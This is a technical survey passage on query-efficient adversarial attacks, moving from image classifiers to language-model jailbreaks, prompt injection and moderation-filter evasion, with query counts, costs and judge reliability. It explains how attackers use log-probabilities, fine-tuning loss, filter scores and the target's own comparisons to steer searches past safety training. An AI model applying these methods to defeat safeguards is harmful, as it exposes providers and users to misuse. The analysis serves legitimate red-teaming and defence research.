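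Square Attack counts as a score-based method, but at each step it uses the scores only to check whether the new image does better than the best one so far. It would work just as well with an interface that returned only the label and an exact comparison of the two images. This agrees with the theory for smooth convex problems, where exact comparisons are nearly as useful as exact values, although a classifier is not a convex function.

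An attack that uses scores can also do worse than one that sees only the predicted label. Chen and Gu tested both kinds on several classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, with up to 40,000 queries per image of 32 × 32 pixels. With adversarial training, a standard defence, the classifier kept 54.0% accuracy against RayS, which uses only labels, and 52.7% against Square Attack, which uses scores, so the type of feedback made little difference at this number of queries. With another defence, RayS lowered accuracy to 42.5%, while Square Attack left it at 58.2% and a white-box attack that used gradients left it at 62.1%. Chen and Gu's explanation is that the other attacks optimise a stand-in for success, which may not show how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas RayS measures the distance to the decision boundary directly. A jailbreak search guided by the probability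 of the first token can have the same problem, because that probability may not show how close a prompt is to succeeding.

### Goals, limits and knowledge of images

In these tests, the attacker's goal affected the number of queries more than the type of feedback did. On Inception-v3, with changes to the image limited to 0.05, Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries to produce any wrong label and 2,859 to produce a chosen one, about 120 times as many. (Ilyas and colleagues needed 11,550 for the same targeted task in 2018, about four times as many as Square Attack.) The size of the permitted change mattered about as much as the feedback. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.05 to 4/255, about 0.016, to make the changes imperceptible, the median for any wrong label on ResNet-50 rose from 11 queries to 213.

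The number of pixels had surprisingly little effect on the number of queries. RayS took a median of 344 queries on small images with 3,072 numbers each and 296 on ImageNet images with 49 times as many, though the limits and networks also differed. Attackers don't need to treat each pixel separately, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects. Knowing how these networks process images reduced the number of queries almost as much as having the scores did. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels but scattered them instead of grouping them in squares, the mean on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 339.

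Later label-only methods have mostly tried to add such knowledge or to waste fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without measuring the distance to the boundary in either. The attacker tries both at the same distance, and if only one gives a wrong label, that one is better, so two yes-or-no answers can provide a comparison. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) guide the search with gradients from substitute models that the attacker can inspect, which replaces some of the queries to the target. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports fewer queries than 13 earlier methods, and one version of its attack also uses substitute models.

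*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks and found that newer networks with smoother decision boundaries resist them better than ResNet-50 does.

### Why a wrong label is a good place to start

Zheng and colleagues note that score-based attacks start from an image the model labels correctly, while label-only attacks start from one it labels incorrectly. Labels change only at the model's decision boundary, so a label-only attack needs an image on the other side to locate that boundary.

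For image classifiers, that image is easy to find, because any ordinary photograph of a dalmatian already gets the label "dalmatian". The only problem is that it looks nothing like the cat the attacker wants to disguise, and the attacker can measure that difference without a query. The attacker then has to reduce this known distance while the classifier keeps returning "dalmatian", which is the situation that the theorems on membership oracles assume.

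Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how much the starting image affects an attack's success. They ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, using 224 × 224-pixel images, a loose perturbation limit of 0.2 and a cap of 5,000 queries. RayS, which starts without a photograph of the target class, failed on all 1,000 images. HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5% with one such photograph. Their own method, which tries many altered versions of the photograph before refining, succeeded on 40.2% with one photograph and 77.4% with 30. In a separate test, a direction derived from a target-class photograph led to the target label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a direction derived from some other photograph.

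Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, also argue that earlier research neglected the starting direction. They choose theirs from patterns in the original image, without using any queries, and aim for attacks that take fewer than 100 queries.

Someone looking for a jailbreak has no equivalent of the dalmatian photograph, because a prompt that gets a harmless answer doesn't count as a success. Until the attacker finds a prompt that gets the forbidden answer, label-only search is closer to the targeted test of RayS, where 5,000 queries per image produced nothing. The low label-only query counts from 2020 are for untargeted attacks, where almost any random image already succeeds.

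Attackers can also change pixels by arbitrarily small amounts, so repeated halving can get them extremely close to a boundary. A prompt changes by at least one character at a time, and changing a single word can alter its meaning. The query counts for images therefore can't be used to estimate those for text, though they may carry over better to language models that also accept images.

These classifiers nearly always gave the same label to the same image. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested one exception, a defence for handwritten digits that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input. The vote made labels unpredictable near the boundary and disrupted the repeated halving, so they made the search coarser. With a limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 82% of images within 2,000 queries. Labels varied only in a narrow zone between two regions of steady answers. The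 halving method would almost always treat a prompt that works once in 10,000 tries as refused.

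## Language model experiments with token probabilities

Researchers adapted score-based search from images to language models in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for its leading models. Those models are now old, and providers have since restricted much of what the attacks relied on, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models. The studies still show how many queries a search took when the interface returned scores.

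### A compliant opening as a score

Attackers replace the success probability *p* with the probability that the reply begins with a particular compliant opening, such as the word "Sure". This score can rise even while the model refuses every time. The search resembles Square Attack on images. The attacker attaches a string of tokens to the request, changes part of the string at random, and keeps the change only if it makes the opening more likely.

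Let *q* be the probability of the chosen opening, *s* the chance that a harmful answer follows it, and *u* the chance of a harmful answer after any other opening. Then

*p* = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *u*,

and the search sees only *q*. Suppose *u* is 0 and the search raises *q* from 0.01 to 0.9. If *s* is 0.8, *p* rises from 0.008 to 0.72. If *s* is 0.05, *p* never gets above 0.045. A change can also raise *q* while lowering *s*, and the search will keep it even if *p* has fallen.

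### Queries and costs in 2024

The best-known study is *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who had earlier helped to develop Square Attack. They combined a hand-written prompt with random search and tested 50 harmful requests. Each search could run for 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times, for a maximum of about 100,000 queries per request, though one run was usually enough. GPT-4 judged the attack successful on every request against GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and on 96% against GPT-4 Turbo. When the search started from a string that had already worked on an easier request, most requests took fewer than 200 steps, and fewer than a tenth took 4,000.

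*JailbreakBench* (2024), a shared set of 100 harmful requests with a different judge, reports that the same attack averaged 2 queries on Vicuna (89% success), 3 on GPT-3.5 Turbo (93%), 25 on Llama 2 7B (90%) and about 1,000 on GPT-4 (78%). These counts leave out the queries spent on developing the prompt and finding the starting string. An average of 2 or 3 means that the prepared prompt nearly always worked at once, so those averages barely measure how many queries the search needs.

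In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) used no hand-written prompt. They used gradients from an open model, Vicuna 7B, to choose promising changes to the attached string, then scored those changes on the target. Human labellers decided whether the replies were harmful. The table compares PAL with TAP, which reads only text replies and relies on helper models. The last two columns assume that every failed run used its full budget, which was 25,000 queries per request for PAL and about 92 for TAP.

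| Target | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries in successful runs | Queries per success, with failures | Cost per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | PAL | 48% | 10,700 | about 37,800 | $5.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | TAP | 4% | 66 | about 2,300 | $132 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | PAL | 78% | 1,700 | about 8,800 | $1.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | TAP | 80% | 23 | about 46 | $2.68 |
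| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | PAL | 70% | 3,700 | about 14,400 | $2.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | TAP | 58% | 29 | about 96 | $5.54 |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, TAP took far fewer queries than PAL despite getting less feedback. TAP starts with much better candidates because its helper model writes meaningful prompts, whereas PAL tries strings of near-random tokens. TAP still costs more, because most of the money goes to the model that grades its attempts. On Llama 2, TAP's prompts almost never worked, and the scores helped far more. The TAP success rates for Llama 2 and the June version come from an earlier paper with a slightly different success criterion, and the Llama 2 rate is based on about two successes. The image experiments partly isolated the value of the feedback, but this comparison doesn't, because the attacks also differ in how they generate prompts.

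求得 one score can also take more than one query. Sitawarin and colleagues' target openings averaged 18 tokens, and OpenAI's interface at the time listed only the five most likely tokens at each position, so computing the probability of a full opening could take 36 queries. At 32 candidates per step, the whole query budget would have covered 21 steps. They kept the attack within the query budget by dropping a candidate as soon as the model departed from the target opening.

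Gradients added less than one might expect. In a separate test with full access to Llama 2 7B, the improved version of GCG by Sitawarin and colleagues produced the target opening for 94% of requests after 1,000 steps. When they chose the changes at random and used only exact scores, the success rate was 78%, compared with 56% for the original GCG with gradients. But 1,000 steps at the default 512 candidates per step require about half a million scores, 20 times the query budget they allowed for a black-box attack.

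In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) set the stricter goal of making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce an exact harmful sentence. The score measures this goal directly, so a high score can't be misleading. They report cost rather than query counts, and they capped spending at $1 for each of 574 sentences. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the sentences within 10 cents each and on 86.0% within 20 cents, and the whole experiment cost $80. Most failures were on sentences longer than the 20-token prompt. With a 40-token prompt and a $2 cap, the attack succeeded on all 39 of the long sentences it had failed on before.

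They also measured the noise. Over 1,000 identical queries, the log-probability of one sentence had a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst candidates that the search kept usually differed by at least 3. If the noise were the same for prompts A and B from the earlier example, whose log-probabilities differ by 0.41, one reading of each would almost always rank them correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues, however, found that noise made random search less effective on OpenAI's models.

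### What the starting prompt contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues report several of their results in stages, which helps to separate the prompt from the search.

| Model | Hand-written prompt alone | With random search | With search from a reused string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
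| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, general prompt | 0% | little better | not reported |
| GPT-4o, custom prompt | 72% | not reported | 100% |

Search accounted for nearly all the visible success on Llama 3, and the prompt accounted for all of it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, search helped only after the prompt was changed. R2D2, an open model trained to resist the kind of strings GCG attaches, is a similar case. The general prompt succeeded on 8% of requests, and search from a reused string raised this only to 12%. A differently structured prompt succeeded on 90% without any search.

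The contributions of the prompt and the scores are hard to separate completely. Andriushchenko and colleagues refined the custom prompt for GPT-4o by hand, using log-probabilities on one request as a guide. The prompt in turn made the scores usable, because with a suitable prompt the word "Sure" usually appeared among the 20 tokens that OpenAI listed, even if the model went on to refuse. A good starting prompt thus reduces the problem of scores being unavailable for very unlikely tokens.

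Hayase and colleagues tested how much the starting prompt matters. A prompt designed to elicit the target sentence produced it immediately in 28% of cases. When they started from random tokens instead, the search succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 sentences. In score-based image attacks, they note, the initial change to the image barely affects the success rate. With a string of tokens, a poor start can apparently keep the search from succeeding within a practical number of queries, even when the model returns a score after every step.

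Search sometimes succeeds without a hand-written prompt. Sitawarin and colleagues succeeded on 26% of requests against Llama 2 7B within 25,000 queries, choosing changes at random rather than using a second model to guide the choice. The corresponding figure with a hand-written prompt is 50%, but the query budgets and judges differed.

None of the staged results shows what random changes would have achieved without scores. A search that tries thousands of strings has many chances to succeed by luck. In He and colleagues' tests, Best-of-N, which uses no scores, succeeded on nearly every request against Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the gain in the table's "random search" column may therefore come just from trying many random changes.

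A string found with scores can also work on a model that doesn't return any. Claude 3 Sonnet returned no log-probabilities. The hand-written prompt alone succeeded on 2% of requests in one try each. With the addition of a string that Andriushchenko and colleagues had optimized on GPT-4, the prompt succeeded on 86%. The same method failed completely on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, so hiding scores gives uneven protection when similar models return theirs.

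### Scores from filters and training services

Other services can return useful numbers even when the chat interface returns only text. OpenAI's moderation service rates a text in several categories of harm and flags it if any score is too high. Hayase and colleagues attached strings to harmful sentences and used the sum of the scores to guide their search for strings that would avoid a flag. The service initially failed to flag 34% of the sentences. After 320 queries per sentence, sent in ten batches, it failed to flag 91% with a 20-token string attached.

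A universal string took many more queries to find. After 64,000 queries in 2,000 batches, one 20-token string kept the filter from flagging 99.2% of sentences not used in the search. A 5-token string took about 1.3 million queries to reach 94.8%. Filter scores help with only one part of a jailbreak, but the theory of yes-or-no answers suggests that solving one part separately can save a great many queries.

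Fine-tuning services let customers train a model further on their own examples. These services often report a training loss, a number that falls as the model gives the desired answer a higher probability. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used Google's service with settings that left the model almost unchanged, so the loss became a noisy score for the original model. The paper tested prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document or web page that a model processes for someone else. Each attack made 90 training calls that scored 1,000 candidates each, for a total of 90,000 scores. Checking the results took roughly another 900 ordinary replies.

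Their study includes the control missing from the jailbreak experiments. They ran the same search with random numbers in place of the loss.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search guided by training loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |

Only a little over half of the improvement came from the signal, and the rest came from trying many variants and keeping the best, which required no useful score. When Labunets and colleagues reused the strings from Gemini 1.0 Pro on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the search using the loss and the search using random numbers did about equally well, at 86.5% and 82.5%.

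Training calls were free, and all the ordinary replies together cost less than $10. One attack took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In April 2025, Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single example or keep the model nearly unchanged during training.

### When a likely opening leads nowhere

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, examined what models write after a compliant opening. They ran GCG on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled 800 replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 usually gave the compliant opening and then an incomplete or unfaithful answer, such as gardening advice in reply to a question about planting a bomb.

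As scores improved and the target opening became more likely, outright refusals became rarer and useless answers more common, but the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then forced the models to begin with the target opening, which in effect sets *q* to 1, and most answers still failed. In the earlier formula, *s* was low, and the search could not detect or improve it.

Zhu and colleagues selected target openings that were natural for each model and tended to lead to full answers. With the same GCG search, this raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the search could rewrite the whole prompt. A safeguard that holds against one target opening may therefore give little protection against another, and a search may fail more because its score is bad than because the model is robust.

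The score can also miss successes. Of the 37 harmful replies that Sitawarin and colleagues obtained from the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 6 began with the exact target opening. Some began with a slightly different phrase, and others went straight to the content. A search that stopped only at the target opening would have continued after the other 31 replies, even though they were successes.

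Andriushchenko and colleagues also found a problem with longer attached strings. At 60 tokens, the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. This length had the lowest attack success rate of those they tried, though not the lowest average score.

Weak judges can hide all of this, because many of them also look for signs of compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. A judge that matched keywords put the attacks' average success rate at 96.0%, while a language model that assessed the content put it at 2.7%. In *JailbreakBench*, a keyword judge agreed with human experts on only 56% of examples. GPT-4 agreed with them on 90%, but even it gave top marks to some replies in which Claude 2.1 had copied an outline without filling it in. The near-perfect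 success rates from 2024 may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Newer models and hidden reasoning

Few researchers have repeated these searches on newer models. Zhang and colleagues did so in 2025 to provide a comparison for their own method. The searches succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo but only 56% against GPT-4.1 mini. Better safety training may explain the lower figure, but a poorly suited starting prompt or target opening could also lower the success rate, as the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3 show.

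When a model reasons before it answers, its first token belongs to the reasoning and may not indicate whether it will comply. An interface could still return log-probabilities for the first token of the final answer, but these would depend on the particular reasoning that came before. A compliant opening will be extremely unlikely if the reasoning ends in a decision to refuse, as will a refusal if it ends in a decision to help.

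Suppose a model decides in its reasoning to help with probability 0.0001 on prompt A and 0.00015 on prompt B. On nearly every query, the model would decide to refuse, and the attacker would see the log-probability of compliance after that decision. This number need not differ between the prompts, even though B is 50% more likely to succeed. To measure the difference, an attacker would have to sample many lines of reasoning and average the probabilities, which takes about as many queries as counting successes in plain text. The more completely the reasoning determines the answer, the less information a log-probability adds beyond a yes-or-no reply.

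This argument still needs a direct test. Kaneko and Baldwin's results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 are too unclear to confirm or refute it, and the other searches described here targeted models that answer immediately.

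## Language model experiments with stated confidence and comparisons

An attacker who sees only text can ask the target model how likely it is to refuse a prompt, or which of two prompts it is more likely to refuse. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues built a search on such answers. The attacker changes a random part of a string attached to the request and keeps the change if the target model rates the new version as less likely to be refused than the old one. The log-probability searches worked the same way but used a score to decide which changes to keep.

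### Asking for a number

In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to rate its confidence on a scale that started at 1, but it mostly answered 0, 5 or 95.

Stated confidence is coarse on ordinary questions too. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples in 12 sets of questions.

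A model's stated confidence can also change because of how a question is worded. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence of Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 without changing what a question meant. Random synonyms, swapped neighbouring words and deletions lowered it on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions. Many of the models' answers changed as well. But when GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a confidence number, a more selective method of substituting synonyms changed the number on just 3.5% of questions in two of the three question sets.

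A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in an answer supplied by the user, and finds that models are overconfident in their own. So when a rating rises, a searcher can't tell whether the prompt has become more likely to work or the wording has only affected the rating.

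### Comparisons and the size of the gap

Comparisons did much better in the same test. Qwen preferred the worse of two pictures only when their logits were close. Its more common mistake was rejecting a real improvement.

The two errors affect the search differently. Suppose one change in ten is an improvement, and the model accepts 40% of improvements and 1% of the other changes. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the searcher keeps 40 good changes and 9 bad ones. A perfect judge would have kept all 100 improvements, so the missed ones make the search 2.5 times slower. If the model accepted 5% of the other changes instead, the searcher would keep 45 bad changes, more than the good ones. The search could still make progress if the bad changes did little damage, as they would if the model made this error only on close pairs.

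An oracle that becomes more reliable as the gap grows resembles Jamieson and colleagues' noisy comparison oracle with κ above 1. But their theorem requires every answer to be right more than half the time, so it doesn't cover a model that usually rejects some kinds of improvement.

Shrivastava and colleagues use a model of comparisons that fits the theory more closely. They asked language models which of two questions they were more confident of having answered correctly, and turned many such answers into scores with methods used to rank chess players. One of these, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a strength *s* and assumes that

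P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

When two strengths are close, the probability that a comparison favors the stronger one exceeds one half by about a quarter of the difference between their logarithms. Halving that difference halves the excess, which is the case κ = 2.

If a target model compared prompts A and B from the earlier example in this way, with strengths proportional to their success probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00015, it would choose B 60% of the time. About 265 independent comparisons would then be enough to separate the prompts, while counting refusals took 1.1 million tries per prompt at the same 5% error rates. But this assumes that the model's choices would reflect a difference between two prompts it almost always refuses, which nobody has shown. Repeated comparisons may also repeat the same mistake, in which case they would not be independent.

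Shrivastava and colleagues found modest gains from comparisons. They tested five models on 14 sets of questions and scored each model's accuracy when it could skip the questions it was least sure of. Comparisons improved this score by 3.5% on average over direct ratings and by 1.7% over a method that combined repeated ratings. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the combined ratings did slightly better than comparisons.

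### Jailbreaks within 200 queries

Zhang and colleagues then tried to jailbreak six models with 50 harmful requests and a limit of 200 queries per request. They started from the hand-written prompts and strings of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini served as judges, and a reply counted as a success if a judge found harmful content in it. The last column adds 200 queries for each failure.

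| Target | Success before search | Success with comparisons | Published mean queries | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 | about 379 |

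In a second test, the attack on Claude Sonnet 3.5 started from a random string and succeeded on 78% of requests, with a mean of 27.9 queries. If failed runs were counted at 200 queries each, the 22% that failed would have added 44 to the mean by themselves. This mean, like the one published for Claude Sonnet 4, is too low to include them, so both averages probably cover successful runs only. Zhang and colleagues describe the averages only as the number of queries the method required, so it is unclear whether they include the tries that check if a candidate works.

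With failures included, the random start raises the number of queries per success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 12.5 to about 84. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack still succeeded on every request, and the mean rose only from 15.2 to 16.6 queries. Zhang and colleagues call the replaced text both a template and a suffix, so the hand-written part of the prompt may have stayed in place. If it did, this is a much weaker test of a poor start than the one by Hayase and colleagues, whose search from random tokens nearly always failed.

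The low counts also make it unclear how much the comparisons contributed. Five comparisons provide at most five bits, enough to choose one of 32 options but not to build an effective string of random tokens from nothing. Chance may explain much of the success on GPT-4.1 mini, where the starting prompt worked on 28% of requests. If every random variant had a 28% chance of working on every request, trying variants without feedback would take 3.6 tries on average, and 12 tries would succeed on 98% of requests.

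A blind search might have done as well even on the models that began at 0%. A prompt that works 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of failing on all 50 requests, and at that rate a blind search takes about 17 tries. The searches on Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 took about 15 and 12. These figures are rough, because some requests are harder than others and the true starting rates may be far below 5.8%. A control search that kept changes at random, like the one Labunets and colleagues ran, would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

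### Comparisons against log-probabilities

Searches using comparisons and searches using log-probabilities both succeeded on 100% of requests to the two Llama models and GPT-4 Turbo, so success rates don't distinguish the two methods on those models. The results don't include query counts for the log-probability searches. On GPT-4.1 mini, comparisons succeeded on 98% of requests, compared with 56% for log-probabilities.

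A comparison can't contain more information than a pair of exact scores, but the two searches had different objectives. The log-probability search optimized the probability of a compliant opening, but such an opening may not lead to a full answer. For GPT models, the comparison search favored prompts judged less likely to lead to a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing for a compliant opening triggers the model's defences, while a question about two prompts looks harmless. This may explain why the model answers the comparison questions. It doesn't fully explain the poor result with log-probabilities, because that search can continue after a refusal as long as the interface lists the token it needs. The starting prompt may also have suited GPT-4.1 mini poorly, since Andriushchenko and colleagues published it in 2024, before that model existed.

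Zhang and colleagues also ran both kinds of search on prompt injection and image tasks. The prompt injection tests used 56 cases in which a model had to summarize, translate or review a text containing a hidden instruction, and an attack succeeded if the model carried out that instruction. The image tests used 57 photographs, and the attacker had 1,000 queries to make the model deny that a photograph contained the object it showed. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 steps.

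| Task | Target | Before search | With log-probabilities | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0% | 93.0% | 5.3% |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0% | 96.5% | 21.0% |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0% | 82.5% | 47.4% |
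| Images | Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 45.6% | 26.3% |
| Images | Llama 3.2 90B | 0% | 10.5% | 28.1% |
| Images | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 87.7% | 50.8% |

On prompt injection, the two kinds of feedback did about equally well against the GPT models, with each gap being a single case. On images, log-probabilities did far better for five of the six models. The image tests probably measure the feedback better, because every search started from an ordinary photograph that the model recognized, so any success came from the search. The text tests started with a hand-written attack that already succeeded in many cases.

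The theory for smooth convex problems predicts that a search does only slightly worse with comparisons than with scores, but it assumes the comparisons are exact. The image results suggest that a model's own comparisons are far from exact. The exception, Llama 3.2 90B, is hard to explain. The search with log-probabilities failed almost completely against it, so something other than a lack of information must have limited that search.

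Attacks that rely on comparisons fail if the model can't or won't make them. Attacks on Qwen2.5-VL 3B rarely succeeded because it always chose the first picture. GPT-4o mini refused to compare candidate jailbreaks but still compared pictures and prompt injections, and the attacks on it were among the most successful in those tests. Refusing to compare can therefore block this kind of search, but only if the model recognizes the purpose of the question in every form it takes.

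### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are better at such comparisons and therefore easier to attack. The Qwen results support this. From the smallest model to the largest, the success rate with comparisons rose from 5.3% to 47.4%, while the rate with log-probabilities fell from 93.0% to 82.5%. The largest model was somewhat harder to fool when the attacker had good feedback, but its comparisons were also much more useful as feedback. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label also support the conclusion. With comparisons, they failed on every Qwen and Llama model, but on GPT-5 mini they raised the success rate from 70.1% to 79.0%.

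Other results don't fit this pattern. In the image tests, results for the two Llama models differ by one photograph out of 57. On the same task, comparisons succeeded on 45.6% of photographs with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, but on only 26.3% with Claude Opus 4 and 14.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 mini, at 35.1%, was harder to attack successfully than the older GPT-4o mini. In the jailbreak tests, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted far better than Claude Sonnet 3.5. The prompt injection results are mixed. Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 55.4% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues gave the two smaller models extra defensive instructions, which makes these pairs hard to compare.

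A more capable model may well judge its own behaviour better, but this helps an attacker only if the model also answers questions about that behaviour and has a weakness the search can find. Better safety training can make both less likely.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, with paraphrases, and then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

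Accuracy partly reflects a model's general tendency to predict refusal, so Gondil also used *d*′, which removes that tendency. It compares how often the model predicts refusal for requests it later refuses with how often it does so for requests it later answers, by converting both rates to standard deviations and subtracting the second from the first. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 3.51 against 3.25, and GPT-5.2 scored lowest at 2.40. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage therefore came from a less biased threshold and better-calibrated confidence, not from better distinguishing the two kinds of request.

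All four models were much worse at predicting their own refusals on requests they refused only some of the time. For GPT-5.2, *d*′ fell to 0.51 on requests it refused between 20% and 40% of the time. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a model shown two requests, one of which it will refuse, would pick that one 96% of the time with a *d*′ of 2.40 but only 64% of the time with a *d*′ of 0.51. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating in 80% of its errors, so its stated confidence gave little warning of them.

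The test used plain requests rather than candidate jailbreaks, and the models judged them one at a time. A jailbreak search first has to distinguish between prompts that are all refused, which this test doesn't measure. It then has to work through prompts that are sometimes refused and sometimes answered, where the models' predictions were weakest.

### Scores from a second model

Before anyone asked the target to compare prompts, attackers used a second model to score its replies. The best-known example is PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. A judge decides whether each reply is a jailbreak, and the attacker model uses the reply and the verdict to rewrite the prompt. The search runs in 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, so each request takes at most 90 queries. As before, the last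 column counts each failure at the full query limit.

| Target | Success rate | Mean queries in successful runs | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | none |

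When failures are included, the title's "twenty queries" is accurate for Vicuna but not for any of the other targets. The mean of 13.7 queries for Claude Instant 1.2 covers only the three requests out of 100 that succeeded.

The judge in this version of PAIR returns only yes or no, and always "no" until the first success, so any guidance before then has to come from the text of the replies. That guidance seems to have been limited, since PAIR was most likely to succeed against Vicuna on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and further attempts added less and less. In conversations of more than 50 attempts, results got worse because the attacker model began to repeat itself. The choice of attacker model mattered more. The attack on Vicuna succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker and on 69% with GPT-3.5, which has more safety training.

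A second model scores only the replies that the target has already written, so if prompts A and B get the same refusal, they get the same score, even if B is 50% more likely to succeed. The target compares the prompts themselves, so it could in principle favour B before either has worked. Once replies begin to vary, the second model has the advantage, because it can tell a vague answer from a specific one and won't refuse to help if the attacker chooses it well.

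A search guided by a judge's scores can end with a reply that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open models under several attacks. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four other automated judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. That sample was difficult by design, since it left out the ordinary refusals that judges classify easily. A search also keeps these difficult cases, because it stops at the first reply that the judge flags as harmful.

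Judges also miss successful jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 examples. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' majority view 88% of the time, but it labeled 16% of the failures as jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard, which mislabeled only 7% of the failures but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. A search that uses Llama Guard will often continue after it has succeeded, so some of PAIR's query counts may be too high.

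In newer tests, success rates varied widely with the target model. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, ran PAIR and the tree search TAP on 100 requests with a limit of 10 queries. On GPT-4.1 mini, PAIR succeeded on 39% and TAP on 67%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a 2026 model, PAIR succeeded on 2% and TAP on 15%, and even with 40 queries TAP reached only 25%. Zhang and colleagues report 98% for GPT-4.1 mini, but their search had up to 200 queries, began with a prompt that already worked on 28% of requests and used more lenient judges.

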